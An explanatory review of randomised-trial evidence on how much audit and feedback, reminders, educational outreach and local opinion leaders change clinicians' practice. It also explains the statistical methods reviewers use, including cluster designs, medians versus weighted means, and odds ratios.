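# How much audit and feedback, reminders, outreach visits and opinion leaders change professional practice

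## What are these strategies, and how is their effect measured?

Doctors, nurses and other clinicians often do not follow well-supported recommendations. They leave out a drug that would help, order a scan that will not help, or keep using a procedure that better evidence has shown to be outdated. Health services have tried many remedies. Four common ones are to measure clinicians' practice and report it back to them, remind them at the moment of decision, send someone to visit them, and enlist a colleague they respect. Researchers have tested these four in several hundred randomised trials, and the typical gain is a few percentage points. The meaning of that figure depends a good deal on how the researchers measured and calculated it.

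The strategies are meant to close a large gap between the care that research supports and the care patients receive. *Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates from 1998 and 2001 that 30% to 40% of patients do not receive treatment in line with research evidence. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the median control group in trials of on-screen prompts, 39.4% of patients received the recommended care. Researchers presumably choose behaviours with room for improvement, so this figure is a typical starting point for such trials rather than an estimate for medicine as a whole.

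### The four strategies

Most reviews take their definitions from a group within Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health research. *Promoting professional behaviour change in healthcare* (Johnson and May, 2015) presents the group's definitions side by side.

**Audit and feedback** means measuring a professional's performance over a period and reporting the result back to them, usually in comparison with a standard or their peers. *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* (Ivers and Foy, 2025) describes an early audit of major pelvic surgery, published in 1956 by the American epidemiologist Paul Lembcke, which compared the surgeons within one hospital. After the surgeons received the data, they performed fewer operations that assessors judged unjustified. The strategy assumes that someone can measure the relevant part of care accurately and quickly, and that clinicians who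 see a gap between their practice and the standard will try to close it.

A **reminder** is a prompt, on paper or on screen, to take (or avoid) an action when the clinician is making the decision. The main modern form is clinical decision support, which uses on-screen tools in the patient record system to prompt, advise or warn. For example, when a doctor orders penicillin, a pop-up warns that the patient has a serious allergy to it. Timing separates reminders from feedback. Ivers and Foy explain that decision support concerns one decision for one patient during the consultation, while feedback summarises a pattern of practice and works best when no patient is waiting. The distinction is less clear when a system shows a doctor both her overall record and the list of patients behind it.

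In an **educational outreach visit**, also known as academic detailing, a trained person meets professionals at their workplace to change a specific practice. *How are generalist doctors made aware, on an ongoing basis*, a 2025 review, describes a trial in which Fretheim and colleagues used such visits to promote guideline-based prescribing. Doctors in the intervention group prescribed more thiazides, an inexpensive class of blood-pressure drug, than doctors who received the guideline passively, as usual. The other outcomes did not differ significantly. The visits were combined with feedback and computer reminders, so the increase can't be attributed to the visits alone.

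A **local opinion leader** is a colleague whom peers regard as credible and trustworthy, recruited to spread a recommended practice. Researchers usually identify opinion leaders with a questionnaire that asks hospital staff which colleagues are knowledgeable, humane and good at teaching. Flodgren and colleagues distinguish opinion leaders from "champions", whom management appoints and who may owe their influence to that appointment. In one of the 24 trials they reviewed, by Althabe and colleagues, teams of opinion leaders spent 18 months encouraging birth attendants to give oxytocin, a drug that prevents heavy bleeding after delivery, and to perform fewer episiotomies, surgical cuts that were once routine.

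These labels overlap in practice. An outreach visitor may bring a feedback report, and an opinion leader may make outreach visits. The strategy under study is usually delivered alongside others, which reviewers call co-interventions. In Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, the main review of that strategy, 56% of study arms included clinician education and 15% included reminders. Opinion leaders were the only strategy used in just five of the trials that Flodgren and colleagues reviewed.

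The measured effect depends on what the control group received. Suppose one group of hospitals gets opinion leaders plus a printed guideline. If the control hospitals get nothing, any difference between the groups is the effect of both components. If they get the same printed guideline, the difference is the effect of adding the opinion leaders. Flodgren and colleagues report such comparisons both separately and together, and the second kind is more useful to a reader who wants the effect of one strategy.

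### What a Cochrane review is, and what its certainty ratings mean

A systematic review, as Cochrane defines it, uses systematic and explicit methods to summarize the studies on a clearly formulated question. The reviewers publish their search terms and their rules for including studies. At least two people normally extract the data independently, and they judge each trial's risk of bias, which is the chance that flaws in its design or conduct pushed the result in one direction.

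The reviewers also rate the certainty of each main result as high, moderate, low or very low, using a scale called GRADE. The rating depends on the risk of bias in the trials, whether their results agree, how precise the estimate is, how directly the trials address the question, and whether unfavourable results may have gone unpublished. A high rating means that further research is very unlikely to change the reviewers' confidence in the estimate. A moderate rating means that further research is likely to affect that confidence and may change the estimate. A very low rating means that the reviewers are very uncertain about the estimate.

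The certainty rating describes how far to trust an estimated effect, regardless of its size, so reviewers can be highly certain that a strategy has a tiny effect. Most of the main adherence results for these strategies are rated moderate or close to it. For opinion leaders, this was because most of the trials had a moderate or high risk of bias.

### Why the trials allocate whole practices

Drug trials can allocate patients individually, but this works badly for strategies aimed at clinicians. A doctor who has read a report on her antibiotic prescribing cannot forget it when she treats a patient in the control group, and her colleagues may hear about it too. Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024), in *Including variants on randomized trials*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, call this "contamination" and give it as one of the main reasons for running a cluster-randomised trial. Such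 trials allocate whole practices, hospitals or clinicians to each group, rather than single patients. Of the 129 trials that Kwan and colleagues included, 113 used clusters.

Patients of the same practice resemble one another because they share doctors, habits and a neighbourhood, so the fiftieth patient from a practice adds less information than the first patient from a new one. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC). At an ICC of 0, patients within a cluster are no more alike than patients from different clusters. At an ICC of 1, as HealthKnowledge's *Clustered data* puts it, all responses within a cluster are identical, and the effective sample size falls to the number of clusters.

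Between those extremes, researchers calculate a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the average number of patients per cluster. Take a trial with 2,000 patients in 40 practices, so that m = 50, and an ICC of 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. Dividing 2,000 by 3.45 gives an effective sample size of about 580: the trial is as informative as one that had allocated 580 patients individually. An ICC of 0.05 looks negligible, and Higgins and colleagues describe values below it as typical, but with clusters of this size it removes more than two thirds of the apparent sample.

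Ignoring clustering makes the estimated effect look far too precise, though it does not usually distort the estimate itself. Say the trial has 1,000 patients in each group, and 50% of one group and 45% of the other receive the recommended care. An analyst who treats the patients as independent gets a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 9.4 percentage points and concludes that there is an effect. The correct interval is about 1.86 times as wide (the square root of the design effect) and runs from roughly −3 to 13 points, so the result is compatible with no effect.

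The formula also shows why these trials need many practices. In this example, doubling the number of patients per practice to 100 would raise the effective sample only from 580 to about 670, whereas doubling the number of practices would double it. With 40 practices and this ICC, the effective sample cannot exceed 800, however many patients each practice contributes.

Many older trials did not correct for clustering. Kwan and colleagues found this error in 18 of their 113 clustered trials, and Flodgren and colleagues found it in five of 24. Reviewers can make the correction afterwards if they know the ICC. When a trial does not report one, they often use a typical value from similar studies. This is reasonable, but it means that the width of some published confidence intervals depends partly on judgement.

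Recruitment can also bias cluster trials, and no statistical formula can correct this. If staff recruit patients after learning which group their practice is in, that knowledge may affect whom they recruit. Trials that take their results from the records of all eligible patients are less exposed to this bias.

### From one trial to one number

Adherence, called "compliance" in many reviews, is the share of eligible occasions on which clinicians follow the recommended practice. If 400 of 1,000 eligible patients get the recommended drug, adherence is 40%. Baseline is adherence before the strategy starts. All absolute improvements below are in percentage points of adherence ("points"). A rise from 40% to 45% is therefore 5 points, although the relative increase is 12.5%.

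The simplest measure of effect compares the groups at the end of the trial. But a trial with a few dozen clusters can easily begin with unequal groups by chance, and then part of the final difference was there from the start. The adjusted risk difference corrects for this by taking the difference in adherence between the groups after the trial and subtracting the difference before it.

An invented trial of feedback shows the arithmetic:

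| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback group | 45% | 53% |
| Control group | 44% | 47% |
| Difference | 1 point | 6 points |

The unadjusted effect is 6 points and the adjusted effect is 6 − 1 = 5. This is also the difference between the feedback group's improvement of 8 points and the control group's improvement of 3. Without a control group, feedback would have appeared to cause all 8 points of improvement, although 3 of them would have happened without it, perhaps because of new guidelines or because staff knew that someone was watching.

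Reviewers express every result so that higher always means better. In trials that aimed to reduce episiotomies, for example, Flodgren and colleagues counted the women who did not have one. They used unadjusted differences for trials that reported no baseline, and leaving those trials out did not change the median. Some reviews use only the groups' final results, so a "risk difference" in a review's summary is not always adjusted for baseline.

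The reported effect is normally that of being offered a strategy, whether or not clinicians took it up. *Audit and feedback to change diagnostic image ordering practices* includes a trial of an online feedback system in which 61% of participants logged in at least once. The result also counts the participants who never logged in. This is the right measure for a health service, which can likewise only send the reports, but it understates the effect of feedback on clinicians who read it.

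### From many trials to one number

Reviews condense dozens of trials in one of two ways, and the choice can double the answer.

One way to summarise effects across trials is the median with an interquartile range. Flodgren and colleagues trace this method to a large 2004 review of guideline implementation, and later reviews of these strategies adopted it. Many trials measure several behaviours, so reviewers first take the median improvement within each trial, unless its authors named a single primary outcome. A trial with improvements of 2, 4 and 12 points would enter the review as 4. The reviewers then take the median of these values across trials. The interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the results, shows how much the results vary between trials.

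The alternative is a weighted mean, which gives more weight to larger and more precise trials. In a cluster trial, precision depends on the effective sample size, which is the actual sample size divided by the design effect. The mean is reported with a confidence interval, which describes the uncertainty about the average.

Five invented trials are enough to pull the two apart:

| Trial | Improvement (points) | Effective sample size |
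|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 500 |
| B | 2 | 500 |
| C | 3 | 500 |
| D | 5 | 300 |
| E | 25 | 200 |

The median is 3 points, with an interquartile range of 2 to 5. The simple mean is 7 because trial E raises it. Weighting by sample size lowers the mean to 4.5, since trial E is small. Swapping the sample sizes of A and E, so that the largest effect comes from a large trial, raises the weighted mean to 8.25 but leaves the median at 3.

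Trials in this field report many small gains and a few very large ones. For audit and feedback, Cochrane's median gain is 2.7 points and its weighted mean is 6.2, from the same body of trials. The median is the better guide to what a typical project achieves. The mean is more useful to a health service that plans to run many projects and cares about the total gain, provided that its projects resemble those in the trials, including the few with very large gains.

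A median gives a trial of one small hospital the same weight as a trial of a whole region, and it doesn't test whether the true effect might be zero. Flodgren and colleagues still preferred it because they judged their trials too different in patients, settings and targets for a pooled average to mean much. Kwan and colleagues pooled their trials despite similar variety, partly to show how large the variation was.

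A confidence interval of 4 to 8 points is a range for the average gain, so many projects may fall outside it. It narrows as trials accumulate, and with enough of them it will be narrow even if half the projects achieve nothing. An interquartile range does not shrink in that way, because it reflects differences between projects. Confusing the two ranges is the most common mistake readers make.

### Odds ratios and points

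Some reviews report an odds ratio instead of these averages, which is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. If 40 of 100 patients receive the recommended care, the probability is 40/100, or 0.40, while the odds are 40/60, or 0.67. Probability and odds are nearly equal for rare events but differ more for common ones. In a teaching example from Cochrane (2022), 130 of 165 people are still awake, which is a probability of 0.79 and odds of 3.71.

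The same odds ratio can mean very different things in points, depending on the baseline. Take a ratio of 1.5:

- At a baseline of 40%, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1, which is 50%. The gain is 10 points.
- At a baseline of 90%, the odds rise from 9 to 13.5, which is about 93%. The gain is about 3 points.
- At a baseline of 10%, the odds rise from 0.11 to 0.17, which is about 14%. The gain is about 4 points.

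In the first case, the number of patients who received the care rose by 25%, so a ratio of 1.5 does not mean that 50% more patients receive it.

The choice of measure can change which strategy looks better. If one strategy raises adherence from 40% to 50% and another raises it from 90% to 95%, the first has the larger gain in percentage points (10 versus 5), but the second has the larger odds ratio (2.1 versus 1.5). Norton, Miller and colleagues (2012) prove in *Rank reversal in indirect comparisons* that common measures may rank treatments very differently when the treatments are compared across separate trials.

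Kwan and colleagues note that absolute differences can give less stable averages than odds ratios when trials start from very different baselines, so they ran their analysis with both measures and reached much the same conclusions. Percentage points are easier to use for anyone deciding what to fund, though, because multiplying them by the number of eligible patients gives the number of additional people who receive the care.

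### Adherence and patient outcomes

Nearly all the figures in these reviews measure what clinicians did, not whether patients fared better. The distinction goes back to Avedis Donabedian, who in 1966 divided the quality of care into structure (the setting and its resources), process (what clinicians do) and outcome (what happens to patients). Adherence is a process measure. Blood pressure and blood sugar fall between process and outcome because they describe the patient but matter mainly as predictors of strokes, blindness and death.

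Kwan and colleagues justify the focus on process by the purpose of the strategies. A prompt is meant to change what the doctor does, and how much the patient then benefits depends on how good the recommended treatment is. Effects on patient outcomes are also much harder to detect. Suppose that 10% of eligible patients will have a heart attack, that a drug prevents one for every 20 patients who take it, and that a strategy raises prescribing from 40% to 45%. Among 1,000 eligible patients, 50 more get the drug and two or three fewer have a heart attack, a drop of a quarter of a percentage point. For an 80% chance of detecting the change in prescribing, a trial needs about 1,500 patients per group. For the same chance of detecting the change in heart attacks, it needs over 200,000 per group, before allowing for the design effect.

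Readers should expect small or undetectable effects on patients, even from a strategy that works. In the trials of decision support, adherence rose by an average of 5.8 points, while clinical endpoints changed by a median of 0.3 points. This does not prove that the extra care was useless, but it does not show that patients benefited either. That conclusion requires separate evidence that the recommended practice helps them.

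That inference is more reliable for some targets than for others. Oxytocin given after childbirth prevents bleeding, so giving it more often should reduce haemorrhage. In the trial by Althabe and colleagues, the rate of haemorrhage fell by 45% in relative terms (confidence interval 9% to 71%). Flodgren and colleagues found two other trials with yes-or-no patient outcomes. Both showed little or no difference, and the reviewers rated the evidence on such outcomes as very low certainty. The inference is weaker for targets such as documentation, where a doctor can raise her score by writing down what she was already doing. Ivers and Foy also warn that clinicians who receive feedback may manipulate the data so that they appear to reach a target, or focus on what is being measured at the expense of something that matters more to the patient.

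## How much does audit and feedback change clinicians' practice?

Researchers have tested audit and feedback in nearly 300 randomised trials. On average it improves practice, but the typical gain is only about 3 percentage points, and roughly a quarter of the results show no gain. Feedback is supposed to work through a series of steps and can fail at any of them, which partly explains the mixed results.

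### How feedback is supposed to work

Clinicians are poor judges of their own performance. They see patients one at a time and rarely know how often they follow a recommendation across hundreds of patients. According to the 2012 version of Cochrane's review, feedback is based on the assumption that clinicians want to give good care, but that many do not intend to change because they do not know they are falling short.

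Take a doctor who believes that she prescribes antibiotics to a quarter of her patients with colds, when the true figure is half. In theory, her prescribing changes in these steps:

1. Someone measures her prescribing over several months.
2. A report shows her the result next to a target, such as the rate among the best local doctors.
3. She accepts the figure as accurate and is dissatisfied with it.
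4. She decides to prescribe fewer antibiotics.
5. She acts on that decision, for instance by explaining to the next patient why an antibiotic will not help.
6. The next report shows her whether her prescribing has changed, and the cycle starts again.

Ivers and Foy relate this loop to control theory, a psychological account in which motivated people notice a gap between their actual and desired performance and try to reduce it.

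The measurement may be too crude. Many programmes use administrative data or routine patient records because these are cheap and quick to analyse, but they often lack the detail needed to judge whether a decision was appropriate. A record may show that a patient with a cough received an antibiotic but not that the patient had a weak immune system. Differences between one doctor's patients and another's are also hard to allow for.

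Ivers and Foy list three common reactions to feedback. Some doctors object that their patients are not typical, and others that the data are poor. Neither group sees a reason to change, and Ivers and Foy accept that such distrust is sometimes justified. A third group accepts the feedback but does not know how to improve.

An easy target can also stop the process. If a feedback report compares doctors with their peers' average, about half of them learn that they already meet or exceed it. Control theory predicts that doctors who are satisfied with their results will carry on as before.

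Even doctors who are dissatisfied with their own performance may have more urgent things to do than change it. Clinicians can only deal with so much feedback, and some programmes send them dozens or hundreds of indicators without naming the patients who need attention. They can also easily put aside a report that arrives only once.

Finally, the change may be outside the doctor's control. Ivers and Foy describe a trial in 144 general practices in West Yorkshire, England, which tested a package of quarterly feedback reports, outreach visits and computerised support. The reports ranked the practices, suggested ways to improve and included an action plan template. High-risk prescribing fell from 7.2% to 5.2%, a relative reduction of more than a quarter, but the package had no effect on targets such as diabetes control, which also depend on what patients do.

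Many trials left out the parts of feedback that are supposed to help recipients through these steps. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science?* (Ivers, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2014) analysed 62 trials from the 2012 Cochrane review. In 47% of them clinicians received feedback only once, and in 61% the feedback contained neither an explicit goal nor an action plan. *Trends in behaviour change techniques for implementing and de-implementing healthcare practices* (Duncan, Patey and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 261 trials, after recording the techniques that researchers applied to each practice they wanted to change. Researchers compared recipients with other people for about 61% of these practices, but set goals for only 24% and used action plans for only 15%. The averages below therefore describe feedback as researchers have usually delivered it, often without all the parts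 included in the theory.

### What the trials found

The 2025 version of Cochrane's review included 292 trials. Doctors received the feedback in 81% of them. The feedback targeted prescribing in 47% of trials and test-ordering in 35%. Only 9% took place in low- or middle-income countries. The main analysis compared feedback with a control group in 177 trials, which reported 558 yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient received a recommended drug.

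| Summary of the 177 trials | Result |
|---|---|
| Median gain | 2.7 points (interquartile range 0.0 to 8.6) |
| Weighted mean gain | 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2) |
| Odds ratio | 1.47 (95% confidence interval 1.31 to 1.64) |

The results for prescribing and for test-ordering were similar to the overall result.

The mean is more than twice the median, partly because the results are skewed towards large improvements. The upper quartile is 5.9 points above the median, while the lower quartile is only 2.7 points below it, and some trials found gains far above the upper quartile. In the trials up to 2010, Ivers and colleagues found an improvement of at least 10 points in 27 of 98 comparisons. The mean is also calculated in a way that allows for several outcomes coming from one trial. The median appears not to be, so trials that measured many practices and improved few of them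 can lower it.

The odds ratio of 1.47 corresponds to a gain of about 9.5 percentage points at a baseline of 40%, and about 5.5 points at a baseline of 80%.

A lower quartile of zero means that in a quarter of the results, the feedback group did no better than the control group. Feedback may still have helped in some of those projects, because every result includes some chance error. If a programme's true effect is 2 points, a trial of it may well record −1 or 5. Some of the very large gains are probably also partly due to chance. Someone planning an ordinary feedback project can expect a gain of about 3 points, though 0 or 9 would not be surprising.

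Most of the trials behind these figures combined feedback with something else, usually education, so the figures don't isolate the effect of feedback. The effects were larger in trials with more co-interventions. The 2012 version, however, found that feedback alone had a similar effect to feedback at the core of a larger package.

Cochrane rates the certainty of the mean and the odds ratio as moderate. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be low in 46% of the trials, high in 39% and unclear in 14%. In the earlier trials, Ivers and colleagues estimated a larger effect where the risk of bias was high than where it was low, as one would expect if flawed trials exaggerate the benefit, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The main reason for the moderate rating in 2012 was that the results were inconsistent and the reviewers could not fully explain why.

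There is much less evidence on patient outcomes. Only six trials in the 2012 analysis had yes-or-no patient outcomes. The median change was −0.4 points (interquartile range −1.3 to 1.6), and the reviewers rated this evidence as low-certainty. Ivers and Foy describe a French trial with a more encouraging result, which allocated 40 hospital surgical departments to either usual care or quarterly control charts. These charts plot a department's results over time so that staff can see when complications are becoming more common. Specially trained members of the surgical teams led meetings about the charts and drew up improvement plans. The risk of a major adverse event fell by 0.9 points relative to the control hospitals, and the risk of death was also lower. The feedback in this trial was about patients' complications, whereas most feedback concerns steps in their care.

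Cochrane issued another version of the review in June 2026. Its abstract does not explain the amendment and gives the same figures and conclusions as the 2025 version. The analysis still includes trials only up to June 2020. The reviewers repeated their search in February 2022 but have not yet fully assessed the eligible trials they found.

### Has the effect shrunk?

The median gain has fallen with each new version of the review:

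| Version | Search up to | Trials in the estimate | Median gain in points (interquartile range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | January 2001 | 47 | 7 (2 to 11) |
| 2006 | January 2004 | 49 | 5 (3 to 11) |
| 2012 | December 2010 | 49 | 4.3 (0.5 to 16) |
| 2025 | June 2020 | 177 | 2.7 (0.0 to 8.6) |

The reported median effect of feedback fell by more than half in about 20 years. The reviewers changed their methods during that time, which alone could have lowered the median. Other possible reasons are that early researchers chose the practices that were easiest to improve, or that clinicians now receive so many reports that they ignore most of them.

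The most important change was probably which outcomes they counted. In 2012 they used only each trial's primary outcome, or the median if there were several, whereas in 2025 they used every practice that the feedback targeted. Suppose a trial's primary outcome is statin prescribing, which rises by 8 points, and the trial also reports gains of 0, 1, 2 and 3 points for four other targeted practices. Its result is 8 under the 2012 rule, but the median of all five outcomes is 2. Programmes usually concentrate on their primary outcome, so including the others should tend to lower the typical result.

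The reviewers also changed which trials qualified. The 2012 estimate left out trials with a high risk of bias and included only those in which feedback was the core of the strategy. The 2025 version accepted trials with feedback in any arm, even as a minor part of a package. This could have raised or lowered the median, because feedback may be weaker when it is a minor component, but larger packages tend to have larger effects.

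The weighting of trials also changed. The 2012 review weighted each trial by the number of health professionals in it, which gives a few big trials a lot of influence. The effect is easiest to see in outcomes measured on a scale, such as the number of tests per doctor, where the median improvement was 1.3% and the interquartile range was 1.3% to 28.9%. The median can equal the lower quartile if a big share of the professionals are in one very large trial or in a few trials with the same result.

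When Ivers and colleagues applied one method to all the trials up to 2010, the median effect was 5.7 points in 2002, 3.5 in 2006 and 4.4 in 2010, and a trial's year of publication did not help predict its effect. Ivers and Foy report that effects increased slightly over the following decade, and they suggest that better design may be the reason. Noah Ivers led both the 2012 and 2025 versions of the review, so his reading of the trend is well informed but not independent. The published medians fell, though probably mostly because the methods changed. Applying the 2012 rules to the 2025 data would settle the question.

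The 2025 figure of 6.2 points is a mean and the 2012 figure of 4.3 points is a median, so the higher figure does not by itself show an improvement.

### Which kinds of feedback have larger effects?

Designers of a feedback programme have to decide whom to measure, whom to compare them with, who delivers the results and how often. Reviewers have used meta-regression to test whether these choices are associated with larger or smaller effects across trials. The table compares results for trials up to 2010, from the 2012 review and the 2014 analysis, with results for trials up to 2020, from the 2025 review. The 2025 analysis of design features adjusted for baseline performance and the number of co-interventions.

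| Feature | Trials up to 2010 | Trials up to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Low baseline performance | Larger effect | Larger effect |
| Data on the individual, not the team | Not tested | Larger effect |
| Comparison with top peers or a benchmark | Not tested | Larger effect |
| Comparison with the average of all peers | Not tested | No clear difference |
| A colleague's involvement | Larger effect if a supervisor or colleague delivers the feedback | Larger effect with a local champion whom the recipient knows |
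| Format | Verbal plus written better in 2012, no clear difference in 2014 | Larger effect if interactive |
| Help with engaging with the feedback (facilitation) | Not tested | Larger effect |
| Action plan | Larger effect if combined with an explicit target | Larger effect |
| Recipients help to write the action plan | Not tested | No clear difference |
| Number of indicators | Not tested | No clear difference |
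| Repeated feedback | Larger effect | Smaller effect |

Low baseline performance is the most consistent predictor of larger improvements and has appeared in every version of the review since 2003. This is partly because clinicians who already follow a recommendation 95% of the time can improve by at most 5 percentage points. The finding also fits the theory that feedback works by showing clinicians a gap between their practice and the recommendation.

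Most of the other positive results also fit the theory. Clinicians find it harder to blame someone else for poor results when the data are about them individually. Comparison with top peers shows nearly all clinicians that they could do better, whereas comparison with the average reassures about half of them. A colleague they know can vouch for the data, and an action plan helps those who do not know how to improve.

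The 2014 analysis estimated gains of 25 points for feedback from a supervisor or respected colleague, 15 for feedback from the investigators and 9 for feedback from an employer or a professional standards body. It estimated 23 points for an explicit target combined with an action plan, 11 for a target alone and 18 for neither, so a target without a plan seems to be of little use. Gains this large are unlikely, because the median in the same trials was 4.4 points. The model probably produced much higher estimates because it gave rare, successful kinds of feedback as much weight as common ones. Some estimates are also based on very little data, as only four comparisons combined a target with a plan and only three used feedback from an employer or standards body. The ranking is more informative than the figures, but it is also uncertain.

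Repeated feedback is essential in control theory, and most guidance recommends it. In the 2014 analysis, the estimated effect rose with frequency, from 7 points for feedback given once to 14 for feedback given less than monthly, 19 for up to monthly and 28 for up to weekly. But in the 2025 review, repeated feedback was associated with a smaller effect, which the reviewers describe as "contrary to expectations".

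There are several possible explanations. Researchers may use repeated feedback for difficult problems that they do not expect a single report to solve. Trials with repeated feedback may also last longer and measure the effect after the initial enthusiasm has worn off. The earlier result may have been misleading, since only five comparisons involved weekly feedback. The newer analysis may hide differences in frequency if it groups a second report after a year with weekly reports. None of this shows that a second report cancels the benefit of the first, but sending the same report more often will not necessarily improve the result.

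The direction of the intended change may also matter. In trials up to 2010, the estimated effect was 22 points where feedback aimed to reduce a practice and 16 where it aimed to increase one, though only 11 comparisons were of the first kind. Interviews with clinicians before the 2012 review had suggested the opposite, that starting something was easier than stopping. Researchers do not seem to design the two kinds of feedback differently. Duncan and colleagues found that most techniques were about equally common in both, although their statistical models were too unstable to support firm conclusions.

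All of these results are weakened because researchers randomly allocated clinicians to feedback or no feedback, but did not randomly allocate the features to trials. A research team that recruits a respected local colleague may also choose enthusiastic hospitals and spend more money, so recruiting the colleague could appear to increase the effect even if it made no difference. Adjusting for baseline performance and the number of co-interventions removes some of this bias, but no analysis can adjust for every difference between trials.

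The results also depend on which trials are included. In 2012 the reviewers found that feedback worked better when it was both verbal and written. Two years later, much the same team repeated the analysis with about a dozen more trials, all at high risk of bias, and written feedback alone had the highest estimated effect.

### What direct comparisons show

A head-to-head trial avoids this weakness by randomly allocating clinicians to two versions of feedback. If everything else is the same, the difference in results comes from the difference in the feedback's design. Such trials were once very rare. *What do we know about how to do audit and feedback?* describes an earlier systematic review of 85 trials that included only five head-to-head comparisons.

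The 2025 Cochrane review concludes from head-to-head trials that feedback with a peer comparison works better than feedback without any comparison, and that it helps if the design makes it easier for recipients to identify the most important clinical problems and act on them. The evidence for these features is stronger than for the others in the table. The first finding is also consistent with average-peer comparisons not standing out across trials, because comparing clinicians with their average peers may work better than giving them no comparison but less well than comparing them with the best performers.

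Some direct comparisons change too many things at once to isolate a design feature. Ivers and Foy describe a trial in eight rural Kenyan hospitals, all of which received feedback, guidelines, training and aids such as dosing charts. Half of them received the feedback face to face, with a local facilitator and regular supervision, and the other half received it in writing. After 18 months the hospitals with the intensive version did much better on several measures:

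| Recommended practice | Face-to-face feedback and support | Written feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gentamicin, an antibiotic, once a day | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| A larger first dose of quinine for malaria | 91.9% | 66.7% |
| Adequate fluids for severe dehydration | 67.2% | 40.6% |

Much of the apparent benefit of interactive feedback may have come from the supervision or the facilitator. With only eight hospitals, chance differences between the groups could also be large.

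Ivers and colleagues argued in 2014 that it may no longer be ethical to spend money on comparing feedback with usual care for common conditions in common settings, since researchers already knew that feedback had some effect. They wanted trials to compare different versions of feedback instead. Ivers and Foy describe a practical way to do this, called an implementation laboratory. A health service that already sends out feedback randomly allocates recipients to the current report or a modified one. If the modified report works better, it becomes the new standard, and the service tests another change. Each change may add only a point or so, but the gains could accumulate.

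### Antibiotic prescribing

Antibiotics are a good test case because many trials have addressed the same problem in similar settings. *Audit and Feedback Interventions for Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Xu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) combined 56 randomised trials. Its search ran to May 2024, almost four years beyond the trials in the Cochrane analysis.

| Outcome | Trials | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | I² |
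|---|---|---|---|
| Total volume of antibiotics | 21 | 11% (5% to 16%) | 97% |
| Unnecessary prescriptions | 16 | 23% (13% to 32%) | 72% |
| Excessively long courses | 4 | 13% (6% to 19%) | 86% |
| Choice of a broad-spectrum drug | 17 | 17% (7% to 25%) | 96% |

Broad-spectrum drugs kill many kinds of bacteria and tend to encourage resistance, so guidelines often reserve them for particular cases. I² is the share of the variation between trial results that goes beyond what chance would produce.

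All four outcomes improved. In relative terms, the total number of prescriptions fell least, which makes sense because many prescriptions are appropriate, and unnecessary prescriptions fell about twice as much. Relative reductions look larger than the same changes in percentage points. For example, if doctors give unnecessary antibiotics to 40% of the relevant patients, a 23% reduction lowers that to about 31%, a drop of 9 points, but the same reduction from 10% is a drop of only 2.3 points.

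The trials are more consistent in the direction of the effect than in its size. I² values of 72% to 97% mean that most of the variation reflects real differences between programmes, settings or methods of measurement. The results still varied when the analysis was limited to one class of drug in primary care. Xu and colleagues add that outcome definitions differed between trials and that researchers did not consistently check whether the feedback reached clinicians as planned.

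Ivers and Foy describe a Chinese trial whose effect was about ten times as large as the median gain in the Cochrane review. It aimed to reduce antibiotic prescribing for children with upper respiratory infections, such as colds, in 25 hospitals that provided primary care to rural areas. At monthly meetings, staff reviewed each doctor's prescribing rate, and the 10% who prescribed the most had to explain why they had not followed the guidelines. The doctors also received training, and the children's carers received brief education. After six months, prescribing had fallen from 82% to 40% in the intervention group and from 75% to 70% in the control group, an adjusted reduction of 29 percentage points.

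This programme had several features associated with larger effects: much room for improvement in prescribing, data on individual doctors, and discussion with colleagues. It also put pressure on the heaviest prescribers and addressed parents' expectations. The trial does not show how much each part contributed, and few services in countries with lower prescribing rates could expect a similar result.

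### Harms of feedback and peer comparison

Ivers and Foy cite a study by Catlow and colleagues in which endoscopists, who examine patients' insides with a camera, manipulated their results after receiving feedback. Few programmes would detect this because they rarely include "balance measures", which track things that might get worse as a side effect. For instance, a programme to reduce antibiotic use could count the patients who later went to hospital with a serious infection.

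A recommendation that is right for most patients can harm a minority. A feedback campaign in 316 English general practices reversed a rising trend in opioid prescribing for non-cancer pain, and about 15,000 fewer patients received the drugs. This was probably good for most of them. But clinicians often undertreat the severe pain of sickle cell disease, and Ivers and Foy warn that a general message to prescribe fewer opioids could make this worse. They also worry that well-resourced practices will make the best use of feedback, widening the gap between them and other practices.

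The effect on clinicians' morale is less certain. Kluger and DeNisi argued in 1996 that feedback is riskier when people experience it as a judgement of themselves rather than of a particular task. Drawing on this theory, Ivers and Foy suggest that feedback could worsen burnout or make clinicians withdraw from improvement work if they feel it threatens their professional identity. They do not support this with trials that measured burnout, and trials that record only adherence cannot detect it, so the risk is plausible but its size is unknown.

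The risk may be greatest for the designs that seem to work best. Individual results, comparison with top performers and discussion with colleagues make poor performance harder to ignore, but also more personal. Where staff fear blame, managers may keep individual results confidential, which protects staff but prevents the discussions that help them improve. Ivers and Foy recommend including positive messages and concentrating on what could go better in future. The West Yorkshire reports used positive messages for this purpose, but the trial tested the whole package, so it cannot show whether those messages helped.

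## How much do reminders change practice?

Reminders typically raise adherence by about 4 percentage points when they appear on a screen and by somewhat more when they are on paper, although the paper trials are mostly older and many have weak methods. Even with an on-screen prompt, more than half of eligible patients in a typical trial do not get the recommended care. Clinicians ignore many prompts, and forgetting is only one reason they omit care. Making the recommended action the default and blocking an unsafe order had much larger effects in individual trials, but the block also delayed treatment for four patients.

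### What a reminder can and cannot fix

Reminders are meant for clinicians who already know what to do and would do it if it came to mind. Arditi, Rège-Walther and colleagues (2017), in *Computer-generated reminders delivered on paper to healthcare professionals*, attribute part of the gap between evidence and practice to "unconscious acts of omission", information overload and guidance that is hard to access. Preventive care is especially easy to forget because it often has nothing to do with the reason for the visit. For example, a man of 60 who sees his doctor about a painful knee may also be overdue for bowel cancer screening. The doctor has only a few minutes, and nothing about the knee brings screening to mind. A list of overdue tests at the top of the man's chart would remind the doctor to raise it.

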